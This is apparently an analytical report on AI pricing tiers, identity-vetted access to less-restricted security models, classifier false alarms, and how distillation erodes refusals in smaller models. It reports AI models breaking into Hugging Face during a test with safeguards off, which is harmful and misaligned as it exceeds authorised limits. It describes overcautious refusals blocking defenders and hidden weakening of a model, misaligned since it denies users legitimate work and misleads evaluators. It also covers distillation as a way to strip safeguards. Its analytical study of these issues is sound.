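The answer depends heavily on which model is used for comparison. DeepSeek's newer and much cheaper V4.1 Flash scores 33 on Artificial Analysis's general index, against 23 for V4 Pro. At DeepInfra's list price, V4.1 Flash would summarise the contract for half a cent. If it also does the job well enough, more than nine-tenths of Sonnet's price needs explaining. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs 0.3 cents, so it shows no sign of a markup when compared with V4.1 Flash. Evaluators should test open models on the buyer's own tasks and use the cheapest one that passes as the comparison, whatever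 tier its developer puts it in.

List prices can mislead too. Nebius, another host, charges almost the same per token as DeepSeek, but Artificial Analysis paid $13.43 per benchmark task there and $1.77 at DeepSeek. Nebius applied the discount for repeated text to only 55% of that text. Some hosts compress the model, which may change its answers. PitchBook says the lowest prices in the market are below the cost of serving, with investors covering the loss. If so, comparing those prices with closed sellers' prices makes the closed sellers' margins look larger than they are.

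### What the restriction saves

Another way to judge a gap is to ask what it would cost the seller to close it. For two different models, parameter counts seem to indicate that cost. DeepSeek's V4 Flash has 13 billion active parameters out of 284 billion, and V4 Pro has 3.8 times as many active parameters and 5.6 times as many in total. At launch in April, DeepSeek charged 12 times as much for Pro, according to figures quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The difference may be an extra markup on the better model, but DeepInfra, which has no flagship of its own to protect, charges 14 times as much for Pro as for the original Flash. Either costs differ more than the parameter counts suggest, or hosts in general earn more on large models. A price gap three times the gap in active parameters is therefore weak evidence of a damaged good. The comparison is also rarely possible for closed models,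 because their developers seldom publish parameter counts.

A cheaper product is easier to tell from a deliberately restricted one when a company offers the same model on one plan and withholds it from another. Claude's Pro and Max plans charge the same per unit of allowance, but only Max subscribers can use Fable, on which they can spend up to half their allowance. If Anthropic gave Pro subscribers the same option, and Fable used up the allowance in proportion to its cost, each dollar of Pro revenue would have to cover no more computing than a dollar of Max revenue does now. It might have to cover less, since Pro subscribers might leave more of their allowance unused than Max subscribers do. Running cost alone is therefore a poor explanation for why Pro excludes Fable.

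Estimates of Anthropic's margin support the same conclusion. The economist Brad DeLong relays an outside estimate that its gross margin on serving models rose from about 38% to over 70% in a year. At 70%, a contract summary that sells for 24 cents on Fable costs about 7 cents to produce, so a $20 fee would cover the cost of about 280 summaries, compared with 83 at the selling price. The gross margin also has to pay for research, training and staff, so it is higher than the profit margin. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an adjusted operating margin of 11% for the third quarter of 2026.

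Scarce computing capacity remains a possible reason. When every chip is busy, serving one more customer means turning away or slowing down another, which is a real cost even if the electricity is cheap. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Anthropic had five major outages in March 2026, according to *The Era of Subsidized AI Model Usage is Over*, from the investor newsletter UncoverAlpha.

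Sellers have to act before capacity runs out, because delays grow quickly near the limit. *Cloud or On-Premise?* (Zhang, Shi and Tang, 2026) uses a standard queueing formula in which the average wait is (λ/μ) / (μ − λ), where λ is the rate of requests and μ is the rate the system can handle. If the system can handle 100 requests a minute, the average wait is 0.6 seconds at 50 requests a minute, 5.4 seconds at 90 and 11.4 at 95.

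A restriction meant to ration scarce chips should be strictest at busy times and loosen as new data centres open. DeepSeek's prices fit this pattern, since they halve outside weekday peak hours. A usage limit that is equally strict when demand is low does little to ration chips. Excluding a model from a plan is a blunt way to save capacity, particularly if the plan's subscribers can use credits to access that model at any hour.

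### What happens when a rival enters

A good substitute should bring down a price that market power keeps high, but it changes little if the price is high because of costs the rival also faces. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) tries to separate these two causes. The title refers to Moore's law, which Du takes to imply that the price of computing halves every two years.

Du collected the prices of 318 models from OpenRouter on 28 March 2026, but one day's prices cannot show a trend. The half-lives, meaning the time a price takes to halve, come from 60 dated prices of well-known models since 2020.

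| Du's tier | Input price per million tokens | Number of prices | Half-life | Price variation explained by time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Under $0.50 | 23 | 1.10 years | 19% |
| Middle | $0.50 to $5 | 25 | 1.55 years | 31% |
| Flagship | Over $5 | 12 | 3.59 years | 3% |

The fit explains so little of the variation in flagship prices that Du concludes they do not decline steadily. The fits for the other two tiers are also weak.

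Defining the tiers by price causes a more serious problem. A flagship whose price drops from $6 to $4 leaves the flagship tier, so its price cut isn't counted in the flagship trend. Under the same rule, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Neon are middle-tier models today, and Google's general line-up has no flagship. Du also applies the rule inconsistently, since the middle-tier example begins with GPT-4 at $30. The finding that cheap models get cheaper while flagships do not may therefore be due in large part to how the models were sorted.

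Du also reports that models that reason before answering cost on average 31.5 times as much per token as other models. This is the mean of four quarterly ratios of 83.3, 18.8, 0.51 and 23.4. Without the first, the mean would be 14.2. Each ratio uses the price of a single reasoning model. In the first two quarters this was an OpenAI model priced at $15, and the ratio fell from 83.3 to 18.8 because the average price of the other models rose from 18 to 80 cents. Du leaves OpenAI's o3-mini, released in January 2025 at $1.10, out of the calculation but discusses it elsewhere.

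The 0.51 comes from DeepSeek-R1, which entered in early 2025 at $0.55, 96% below OpenAI's o1. Du argues that no firm could profitably sell reasoning at that price if it were inherently expensive, so the premium must reflect market power. This assumes that DeepSeek made money on R1 and that R1 cost as much to run as o1. Du gives a reason to doubt the second assumption by crediting DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design with an 18-fold cut in computing per token. If o1 lacked a similar design, R1's lower running cost could explain much of the 27-fold difference in price. R1's arrival narrowed the gap. In the following quarter, OpenAI's o3, a better model than o1, cost $10, which was a third less than o1 but still 18 times as much as R1.

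Du dates a general acceleration in price cuts to May 2024, when DeepSeek entered the market at 14 cents and OpenAI released GPT-4o at $5. Because a new rival and a cheaper technology arrived together, the date doesn't show whether competition or lower costs caused the acceleration. The reported p-value of 0.005 is also too low, because Du tested every possible date and chose the one with the strongest result. Adjusting for that search gives a p-value close to 0.05.

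Anyone who repeats this test has to allow for how fast AI is getting cheaper anyway. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) finds that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023. For example, OpenAI's o3 cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a hard science test, and under 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for a small fraction of a cent (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) adds that open models threaten the leading companies less than they seem to, because those companies' costs are falling too. A seller that halves the price of a given level of ability in the quarter after a rival's launch may therefore only be passing on its savings.

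Which price an evaluator tracks also matters. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that list prices for the same models fell by only about 10% a year, while quality-adjusted prices fell by about 52%. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens. The quality-adjusted rate is uncertain, since excluding benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data changes it considerably. Still, the comparison suggests that competition lowers quality-adjusted prices mostly through new models, so an evaluator who waits for the old flagship's price to drop may miss the effect. A cleaner test would compare the cost per completed task over time for two products from one seller, only one of which gains a close rival.

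### Speed, waiting and reasoning effort

Sellers can also vary quality without changing the model. In the theory of McDougall and Sankaralingam, a buyer's value for an answer is proportional to (Lmax − L)^γ, where L is the time it takes, Lmax is the longest acceptable wait and γ measures impatience. If buyers will wait ten seconds, a fast tier that answers in two leaves eight seconds to spare, while a slow tier that answers in six leaves four. The extra speed raises the answer's value by 7% for a patient buyer with a γ of 0.1 and by 32% for an impatient one with a γ of 0.4. The impatient buyer will therefore pay more for the fast tier, and the patient buyer will choose the slow one. Using estimates for two generations of Nvidia chips, McDougall and Sankaralingam find that two tiers earn 26% to 66% more than the best single tier when hardware costs are large relative to the value of a request.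 When requests are worth far more than the hardware costs, one fast tier is enough.

The slow tier in this model is slow because it uses bigger batches and cheaper chips, so it is not a damaged good. In the earlier batching example, cutting the batch from 64 requests to 16 makes each answer almost twice as fast and slightly more than doubles its cost. A fast mode at double the price may therefore earn no extra margin. The model also implies the same price per task at any volume, since cost rises in proportion to the number of tasks. This explains flat API prices more simply than TSE's suggestion that providers are putting growth first.

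DeepInfra offers a 20% batch discount on V4 Pro for requests that can wait up to ten minutes for a chip to become available, and charges nothing if none does. Those terms make sense if it is selling spare capacity. A seller that delayed batch work on purpose would return it just as late in quiet hours as in busy ones. A buyer could check for this by submitting identical jobs at different times over several weeks.

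Reasoning effort is harder to judge, because many users never change the default. Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu (2026), in *Keep, Customize, or Exit*, assume that each extra reasoning token adds less accuracy than the one before. A user who chooses freely will buy

r = (1/b) × ln(v·A·b / (p + w))

reasoning tokens, where v is the value of a correct answer, A the most accuracy that reasoning can add, b the speed at which the gain levels off, p the price per token and w the cost of waiting for one more. Suppose a correct answer is worth $1, reasoning can add 40 percentage points of accuracy, b is 0.001, and a token costs $0.00004 (Fable's output price) plus $0.00001 in waiting. The user's best choice is about 2,080 tokens.

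If changing the setting takes no effort, the default has no effect. But if avoiding the change is worth one cent to the user, the user will accept any default between about 1,500 and 2,800 tokens, and the seller's revenue from the reasoning can range from 6 to 11 cents. This economic model has a single, fully informed user, and people who don't know the setting exists would probably accept a wider range of defaults. A seller paid by the token has a reason to set the default high, while a seller paid a flat monthly fee has a reason to set it low, and subscribers may mistake the low setting for a weaker model.

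### Keeping a flagship from rivals who would copy it

Distillation gives sellers another commercial reason to limit access, because a rival can train its own model on a flagship's answers. At Fable 5.2's price, a million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $80,000, plus the cost of the prompts. Du puts the training cost of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at $340 million. The rival still has to train its own model, but the answers can save it some of the expense of working out how to make that model good.

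The seller loses money by facing competition sooner, since in Dall'Ara and Sartori's model it earns money only while no competitor has matched its lead. If a flagship's lead is worth $50 million a month and copying shortens it from eight months to five, the seller loses $150 million, so it may be willing to give up many sales to prevent copying. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar danger for a seller that creates its own competitor by letting customers run its model on their own machines. In their basic model, the seller's profit falls and users gain, though the seller can also gain if users differ enough in how much they value the service.

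Restrictions against distillation should apply to unusually large volumes of requests, groups of linked accounts and the model's full written reasoning, which is especially useful for training. They should also apply at every price, since a well-funded rival can afford the flagship. Keeping Fable out of Pro's allowance does little to prevent distillation, because a rival can buy the same answers through the API. A usage cap on a flat-fee plan is easier to justify, since an uncapped subscription would let a rival collect answers for much less than the metered price.

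## Versions restricted by who the user is

Some versions of a model are unavailable to most customers at any price. The provider decides who may use them by checking who the customer is and what work they do. The clearest case is Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, which cost the same and run on the same underlying model.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but only through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that protect important software. About 40 organisations had access at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. By early June, roughly 200 organisations in more than 15 countries had access, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more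 defenders* (2026) explains that the programme was meant to give defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers had models as capable.

On 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for its Glasswing partners. Anthropic described the two as the same model, with the safeguards lifted in some areas for Mythos 5. Anthropic charged the same for both, $10 for a million tokens of input and $50 for a million of output. Mythos Preview had cost more than twice as much.

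Fable's safeguards include classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. At launch they covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the app told the user. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic said it had made the classifiers stricter than ideal to release Fable sooner, and for a time most questions about biology and chemistry went to Opus, including harmless ones. Developers who use Fable through the API have to set up the fallback to Opus themselves.

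A filter's flag rate for specialists, such as security researchers or biologists, can be much higher than its average over all sessions. Suppose the filter flags 4% of all sessions, and half of the flagged sessions belong to specialists, who account for 5% of all sessions. The filter then flags 40% of the specialists' sessions and about 2% of everyone else's.

Fable and Mythos are the same model, so the difference in their test scores gives an estimate of how much the safeguards lower performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Anthropic attributed the gap to tasks on which the safeguards intervened, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). In November, Anthropic reported scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 on a test of scientific research. The gap probably depends on how many of a test's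 tasks involve the restricted subjects.

Fable fits the economists' definition of a damaged good, because Anthropic starts with the stronger version and pays to run extra classifiers that restrict it. But unlike IBM's faster printer, Mythos costs no more than the restricted version (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so Anthropic is unlikely to be restricting Fable to sell upgrades.

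### Who can get Mythos

When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, only certain US organisations could use it, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Anthropic widened access on 6 October. The table summarises the three levels for security work in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
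| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks and the tools for them | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

The US government takes part in reviewing applications for Specialized Access. The published rules do not mention a country limit for any level.

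An individual has to show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Payment still matters a little, since customers on the Free plan cannot apply, Pro subscribers pay for Mythos with credits, and Red Team Access requires an API or Enterprise account.

A company's own red team, the staff who attack its systems to find weaknesses, must provide evidence of an established security programme and of the team's skill. A small testing firm without the usual industry credentials can qualify if it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers, publishes information about its services and can supply a recent report, contract or client reference. Applicants must also meet security requirements, which get stricter on 15 December. From then on, even Defense Access will require phishing-resistant logins and ban long-lived API keys.

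Approval covers work on the applicant's own systems. A firm that wants to use Mythos for its clients needs a second approval, and Anthropic does not yet accept products that let customers prompt the model directly. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days.

Life scientists apply through a separate programme. Someone approved for security work is still subject to the ordinary biology safeguards, so two "Mythos" users may be using quite different products. An inventory should record the programme and level along with the model's name.

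### OpenAI's verification levels

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI announced Trusted Access for Cyber, which has three levels of permission. According to The Machine Herald (2026), OpenAI announced it alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated "high" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for managing severe risks.

In April, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refused fewer security requests. It planned to give access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, while Anthropic had about 40 partners. OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios. By the end of the month, OpenAI had tightened access to the model, according to the security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026).

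According to OpenAI, by June there were three levels: ordinary GPT-5.5, the same model with looser safeguards for verified defensive work, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised test attacks. In August, OpenAI reorganised them under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue gave approved defenders access to OpenAI's general models without the filters around them, and Daybreak Red added models trained specially for security work.

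OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version carried out advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Red model, completed 95.0%. Removing the outer filters made almost no difference because OpenAI had trained the general model itself to refuse these requests. Approving a user for a level of access may therefore change little if the refusals come from the model. The test doesn't measure how much Blue helps with everyday defence, because it covers work that Blue is not meant for.

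GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of its development and release to strengthen the protections. In tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, but at first only a small group of testers could use its advanced security abilities.

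OpenAI also assigns some Astra users to a more restricted tier, which they don't apply for. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model refuses a wider range of requests from users whom the company flags as potentially high risk. Two people who pay the same and choose the same model can therefore get different answers. Judging this tier requires knowing how OpenAI flags users, whether it tells them and how they can contest a mistake.

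By late November, access depended on both the model and the level, as the following selection from OpenAI shows.

| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

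Individuals can apply for Blue but not for Red. An independent researcher can therefore get looser safeguards on GPT-6 Sol but has no regular way to get them on GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI warns that a purchase or contract does not guarantee access. Google also has a cybersecurity version of Gemini 4 Neon.

### What a filter catches and what it stops

Even accurate filters stop many legitimate users, because few users are malicious. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 sessions, of which 1,000 are malicious. A filter that flags 95% of the malicious sessions and 4% of the others would flag 950 malicious sessions and 39,960 legitimate ones.

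| | Malicious | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 39,960 | 40,910 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 959,040 | 959,090 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The filter flags 4.1% of all sessions, which would fit Anthropic's figure of under 5%. Only 2.3% of the flagged sessions are malicious, so the filter interrupts 42 legitimate sessions for each malicious one it catches. This is worthwhile if catching a malicious session prevents more harm than 42 interruptions cause. Fallback makes each interruption less harmful, since the user gets a weaker model's answer instead of a refusal.

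If the provider cut the filter's false alarms by 60% and the filter still caught 950 malicious sessions, it would also stop 15,984 legitimate ones. Only 5.6% of flagged sessions would then be malicious.

Vetting can do more for the people the filter affects most. Suppose 12,000 of the false alarms fall on professionals who could pass an identity check, and the provider exempts them. Suppose wrongly approved accounts also get ten malicious sessions exempted. The filter would have caught nine or ten of those, so the provider restores about 1,260 legitimate sessions for each extra malicious one it lets through. That trade-off is good for malware analysis, but perhaps not for attacks on a power grid, where one mistake could do enormous harm. This supports stricter checks at the higher levels.

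These numbers are invented, except the 5% limit. To judge a real filter, a regulator needs the share of malicious sessions it catches, the share of legitimate ones it flags, and an estimate of how common malicious sessions are. The percentage of sessions that fall back is not enough, because a very good filter and a very poor one could have the same percentage.

### The safety case and the objections to it

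Checking a user's identity can help because the text of a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. An intruder and a company testing its own network may ask the same question. Answering both helps the intruder, but refusing both leaves the company less protected.

There is some evidence of the danger. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that Anthropic found Mythos needed only 31 minutes to write a working attack on an already public Windows flaw. Astra discovered two previously unknown flaws during a test and used them together. The companies ran these tests themselves, but the results support restricting at least some abilities.

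Restricting access to a model becomes less useful as other developers catch up. Once attackers can download an equally capable open-weight model, refusing to sell them Mythos achieves little, while the checks still slow defenders down. A provider that restricts a model to give defenders a head start should say how long it expects the head start to last and review the restriction when a comparable model appears.

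Refusals by AI models have already hindered defenders. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models in its response, but they refused, so it turned to an open Chinese model, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders met high refusal rates across the leading models. A victim cannot wait two weeks, or even two days, for a review during an attack, so defenders need approval before an attack begins.

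Small organisations find approval harder to get. A large bank probably has the certificates and staff that Red Team Access requires, while a new testing firm must wait a year. OpenAI considers an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security community, which may also favour well-known names. The lowest level is more open. AppSec Santa's author, working alone, was blocked in the morning and approved that afternoon, though this is one case under an earlier version of Anthropic's programme that did not include Mythos.

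Foreign users had even less access while Mythos 5.1 was available only to US organisations. Anthropic was coordinating with the US government on wider access, so the decision was only partly its own. In June, a US export-control directive had suspended both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 along with Providing Mythos 5*.

The provider also chooses whom to trust. OpenAI declined to name the organisations that tested Astra's full security abilities, so outsiders could not check whether it had favoured important customers. Forlini reports that OpenAI regards sales of defensive security as a critical source of revenue, which gives it a financial interest in the choice. Unlike Mythos, GPT-6 Cyber costs twice as much as the general model, GPT-6 Astra. Special training may explain some of the difference, but OpenAI cannot point to equal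 pricing as evidence of its motives, as Anthropic can.

A restriction justified by safety can also serve a commercial interest. Fable's classifiers screen for distillation, which threatens Anthropic's sales whether or not it endangers anyone. Anthropic argues that distillation is a safety risk because a rival can copy a model's abilities and release them without adequate safeguards. That is plausible, particularly for abilities useful in cyberattacks, but the classifiers also keep competitors from copying profitable and harmless abilities. Anthropic has verification programmes for security and the life sciences but describes none for distillation, so outsiders cannot use its treatment of legitimate applicants to tell the two motives apart.

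Fable 5's limits on AI research raised the same suspicion more strongly. Anthropic designed the model to be less effective at helping people build advanced language models, for example with training pipelines or chip design. The system card, the published report on the model's safety tests, gave as one reason that recent models can speed up their own development. It also mentioned, in a passage Willison (2026) quotes, that the terms of service forbid using Claude to build competing models. At first, Anthropic did not notify users when these limits applied.

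Nathan Lambert criticised the hidden changes in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Two days after the launch, Anthropic switched to a classifier like those it used for the other restricted subjects. Lambert welcomed the quick change but wrote that it did not fully restore trust. Hidden limits are especially a problem for evaluators, who may record a deliberately weakened answer as the best the model can do.

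### How the providers reply

Both companies admit that their safeguards stop legitimate work. Matin defended Astra's limits by saying that, without adequate safeguards, the same abilities could make attackers more effective (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*). OpenAI says it will adjust the safeguards to reduce interruptions and expand access through Daybreak, but with GPT-6.2 Astra it has not yet done so for individuals.

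Anthropic has loosened its filters since June. With Fable 5.1, it reported about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in its programming tool, Claude Code. Its biology safeguards now respond 85% less often to harmless medical and elementary biology questions. Part of the drop in cybersecurity interventions came from a policy change that lets Fable look for software flaws but not develop attacks that use them. The 60% figure therefore doesn't measure how much more accurate the filter became.

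The company also had a commercial reason to make these changes. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Competition gives providers some reason not to block customers needlessly, but it helps less when people need abilities that every leading provider restricts.

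Anthropic has also responded by supplying results without direct access to the model. Its Claude Security product uses Mythos to scan a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer cannot ask Mythos to do anything else, which lowers the risk of misuse. Anthropic is helping other security companies build similar products and has set aside $35 million in credits for work on open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Such products help a small firm that wants to repair its own code, but not an independent researcher whose work requires asking new questions. The provider still decides which questions the product can answer.

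### Models that stay inside the company

A provider can also keep its strongest model for itself. The employees who use it then form a tier that customers cannot join, whether by paying or by passing vetting.

Restricting a model to internal use prevents customers from misusing it, but the model can still take harmful actions of its own. An unreleased model that OpenAI has not publicly named played a key role in the attack on Hugging Face, according to Forlini, and OpenAI has since deactivated it. OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards for the test and learned of the attack a week later. It now requires Astra and similar models to pass an alignment evaluation, which tests whether they respect the limits people set, before employees can use them.

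If a provider kept the top tier to itself, it would give up the revenue from selling that model but could still profit from using it. Anthropic's scientists reported that Mythos 5 made parts of drug design about ten times faster. At the time, Fable sent most biology questions to Opus, so a drug company that depended on Fable would have been at a disadvantage if Anthropic had chosen to compete with it. The advantage could be larger in AI development, where a provider can use its best model to help build the next one while safeguards limit what customers can do with the public version.

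Outsiders would also lose most of their ways to check the provider. Customers could not compare the internal model with the public one, and independent evaluators could test the internal model only if the company invited them. A regulator would have no price or terms of sale to examine, so it would have to ask the company whether a stronger model exists, what its employees use it for, who outside the company has tested it, and how quickly the company would report an incident.

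## What happens to safety when a small model is trained from a large one

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos share one set of weights, but a small model such as Claude Haiku has its own. The refusals a flagship learned are stored in its weights, so the developer has to recreate them in the small model. Trained refusals can matter more than filters, as OpenAI found when it removed the outer filters from GPT-5.6 Sol.

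Leading labs routinely distil their own models (teachers) into smaller, cheaper ones (students), according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In experiments on open-weight models, distillation has often made the student more likely to answer harmful requests, though the size of the effect varies greatly. In one study of six models, later safety training more than made up for the loss of safety.

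### How distillation works

A language model gives every possible next token a probability and then picks one of the likely tokens. In distillation, the student trains towards two targets, a reference answer and the teacher's probabilities. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, combine the two in a weighted sum:

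loss = (1 − α) × error on the reference answer + α × divergence from the teacher.

The error is the negative logarithm of the probability the student assigned to the reference token. The divergence is Kullback–Leibler, which is zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's and grows as they differ more. The weight α was 0.5 in these experiments.

Suppose a user asks how to kill a program that has frozen, and the model is choosing the first word of its answer.

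| First word | Reference answer | Teacher | Student before training | Student at lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Press" | 100% | 90% | 60% | 95% |
| "Open" | 0% | 8% | 30% | 4% |
| "Sorry" | 0% | 2% | 10% | 1% |

The student's error is −ln(0.6) = 0.51. Its divergence from the teacher is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.08 × ln(0.08/0.3) + 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.1) = 0.23, so the loss is 0.37. Training changes the weights to reduce the loss, which pushes the probability of "Sorry" from 10% towards 1%. That is an improvement for this question, but the same change may also make the student less likely to begin with "Sorry" when a request really is harmful. Harmless training data contain few refusals, so they would do little to correct this mistake.

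A developer who cannot see the teacher's probabilities can train the student on the teacher's written answers alone. This is called response-based distillation, and it is often the only kind available to someone who uses a closed model through its API.

Quantization and pruning shrink an existing model instead of training another one. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Storing DeepSeek V4 Pro at 4 bits per weight instead of 16 cuts the memory it needs from 3.2 terabytes to 0.8. Pruning deletes weights, or whole parts of the network, that seem to contribute little. Neither method needs a teacher, although developers often retrain a pruned model to recover lost ability. Both can still affect safety, because rounding or deleting weights may cause the model to comply with a request that it only narrowly refused before.

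Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) were studying a different question in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, but their results give a hint about quantization. They trained two control students on ordinary answers with the base weights held in four bits. The attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with, was 2% and 6% for these students and 1% and 4% for the original models. Four-bit training therefore did little visible damage here, but a test of 100 requests cannot detect small changes. Hosts of open-weight models may also round weights differently, so an evaluator should test the version each host serves.

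### Training on harmless data

Budathoki and colleagues distilled three pairs of models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The teachers had 7 to 9 billion parameters and the students 2 to 3 billion. Teachers and students had all already received safety training. The researchers trained the students on about 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

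They also varied the format of the training examples. Chat format uses special markers to show where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins, while plain format presents the same text without them. The table gives attack success rates on two collections of harmful requests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. The fine-tuning column covers students trained on the reference answers in chat format without a teacher.

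| Student and test | Before training | Fine-tuned, chat format | Distilled, plain format | Distilled, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma, HarmBench | 11.6% | 13.3% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen, HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 17.8% | 30.8% |
| Llama, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 28.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| Gemma, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
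| Qwen, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.7% | 34.9% | 41.0% |

Distillation in chat format raised the rate in every row, by between 4 and 35 percentage points. In three of the six rows, students trained without a teacher were slightly less safe than the distilled ones. Much of the damage to Gemma and Qwen therefore seems to come from further training on harmless examples, a risk with any fine-tuning. The teacher clearly made safety worse only for Llama on HarmBench.

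Plain format reduced safety less than chat format did, but it wasn't a reliable fix, since it still raised Llama's HarmBench rate to 30%. Students trained in plain format also gained less in usefulness. The Llama student's score for word overlap with good answers rose from 20 to 25 in plain format and to 29 in chat format. When half the examples were in chat format, Llama's HarmBench rate was 23%, lower than when all or none were.

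The researchers then gave the chat format to only the teacher or only the student. Llama's HarmBench rate stayed between 11% and 13% in both cases. Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's format is the main cause of the damage, but the results of these two mixed settings differed by at most two points. The large losses appeared when both models used the chat format. A student may learn less from a teacher that uses a different format, so its refusals would change less.

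### How the features behind refusal move

When a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers average these numbers over many harmful prompts, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one to get what is called the refusal direction. Harmful prompts tend to lie further along this direction than harmless ones, and a model with a clear gap between the two can tell them apart more easily.

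Budathoki and colleagues measured how far this direction turned, on a scale where 1 means no change and 0 means a right angle. After distillation in chat format, the score was 0.53 for Gemma, 0.54 for Qwen and 0.75 for Llama. The gap between harmful and harmless prompts also shrank, by about half in Gemma, 30% in Qwen and 9% in Llama. After distillation in plain format, every score was at least 0.97 and the gaps hardly changed.

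This fits the results for Gemma and Qwen well, but it doesn't explain Llama's. Llama's refusal direction turned the least in chat format and barely moved in plain format, yet its HarmBench rate more than doubled in both formats. A developer who checks only that the refusal direction is intact could therefore miss a serious loss of safety.

### When the lesson is refusal itself

One possible remedy is to include harmful requests in the training data, along with the teacher's refusals. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) to make small models safer in languages other than English. They collected OpenAI o1-mini's answers to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages and trained three students on those answers. They tested the students on 3,150 other prompts, some in languages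 absent from the training data. The teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the test prompts.

| Student | Before training | Trained on all the teacher's answers | Trained on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Training on the full set made all three students less safe, although the change in Llama was too small to distinguish from chance. Gemma's unsafe answers more than quadrupled. LoRA was not the only cause, because Gemma's rate also rose, to 19.8%, when the researchers trained all of its weights. Three larger students, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also became less safe, by between 1 and 8 points.

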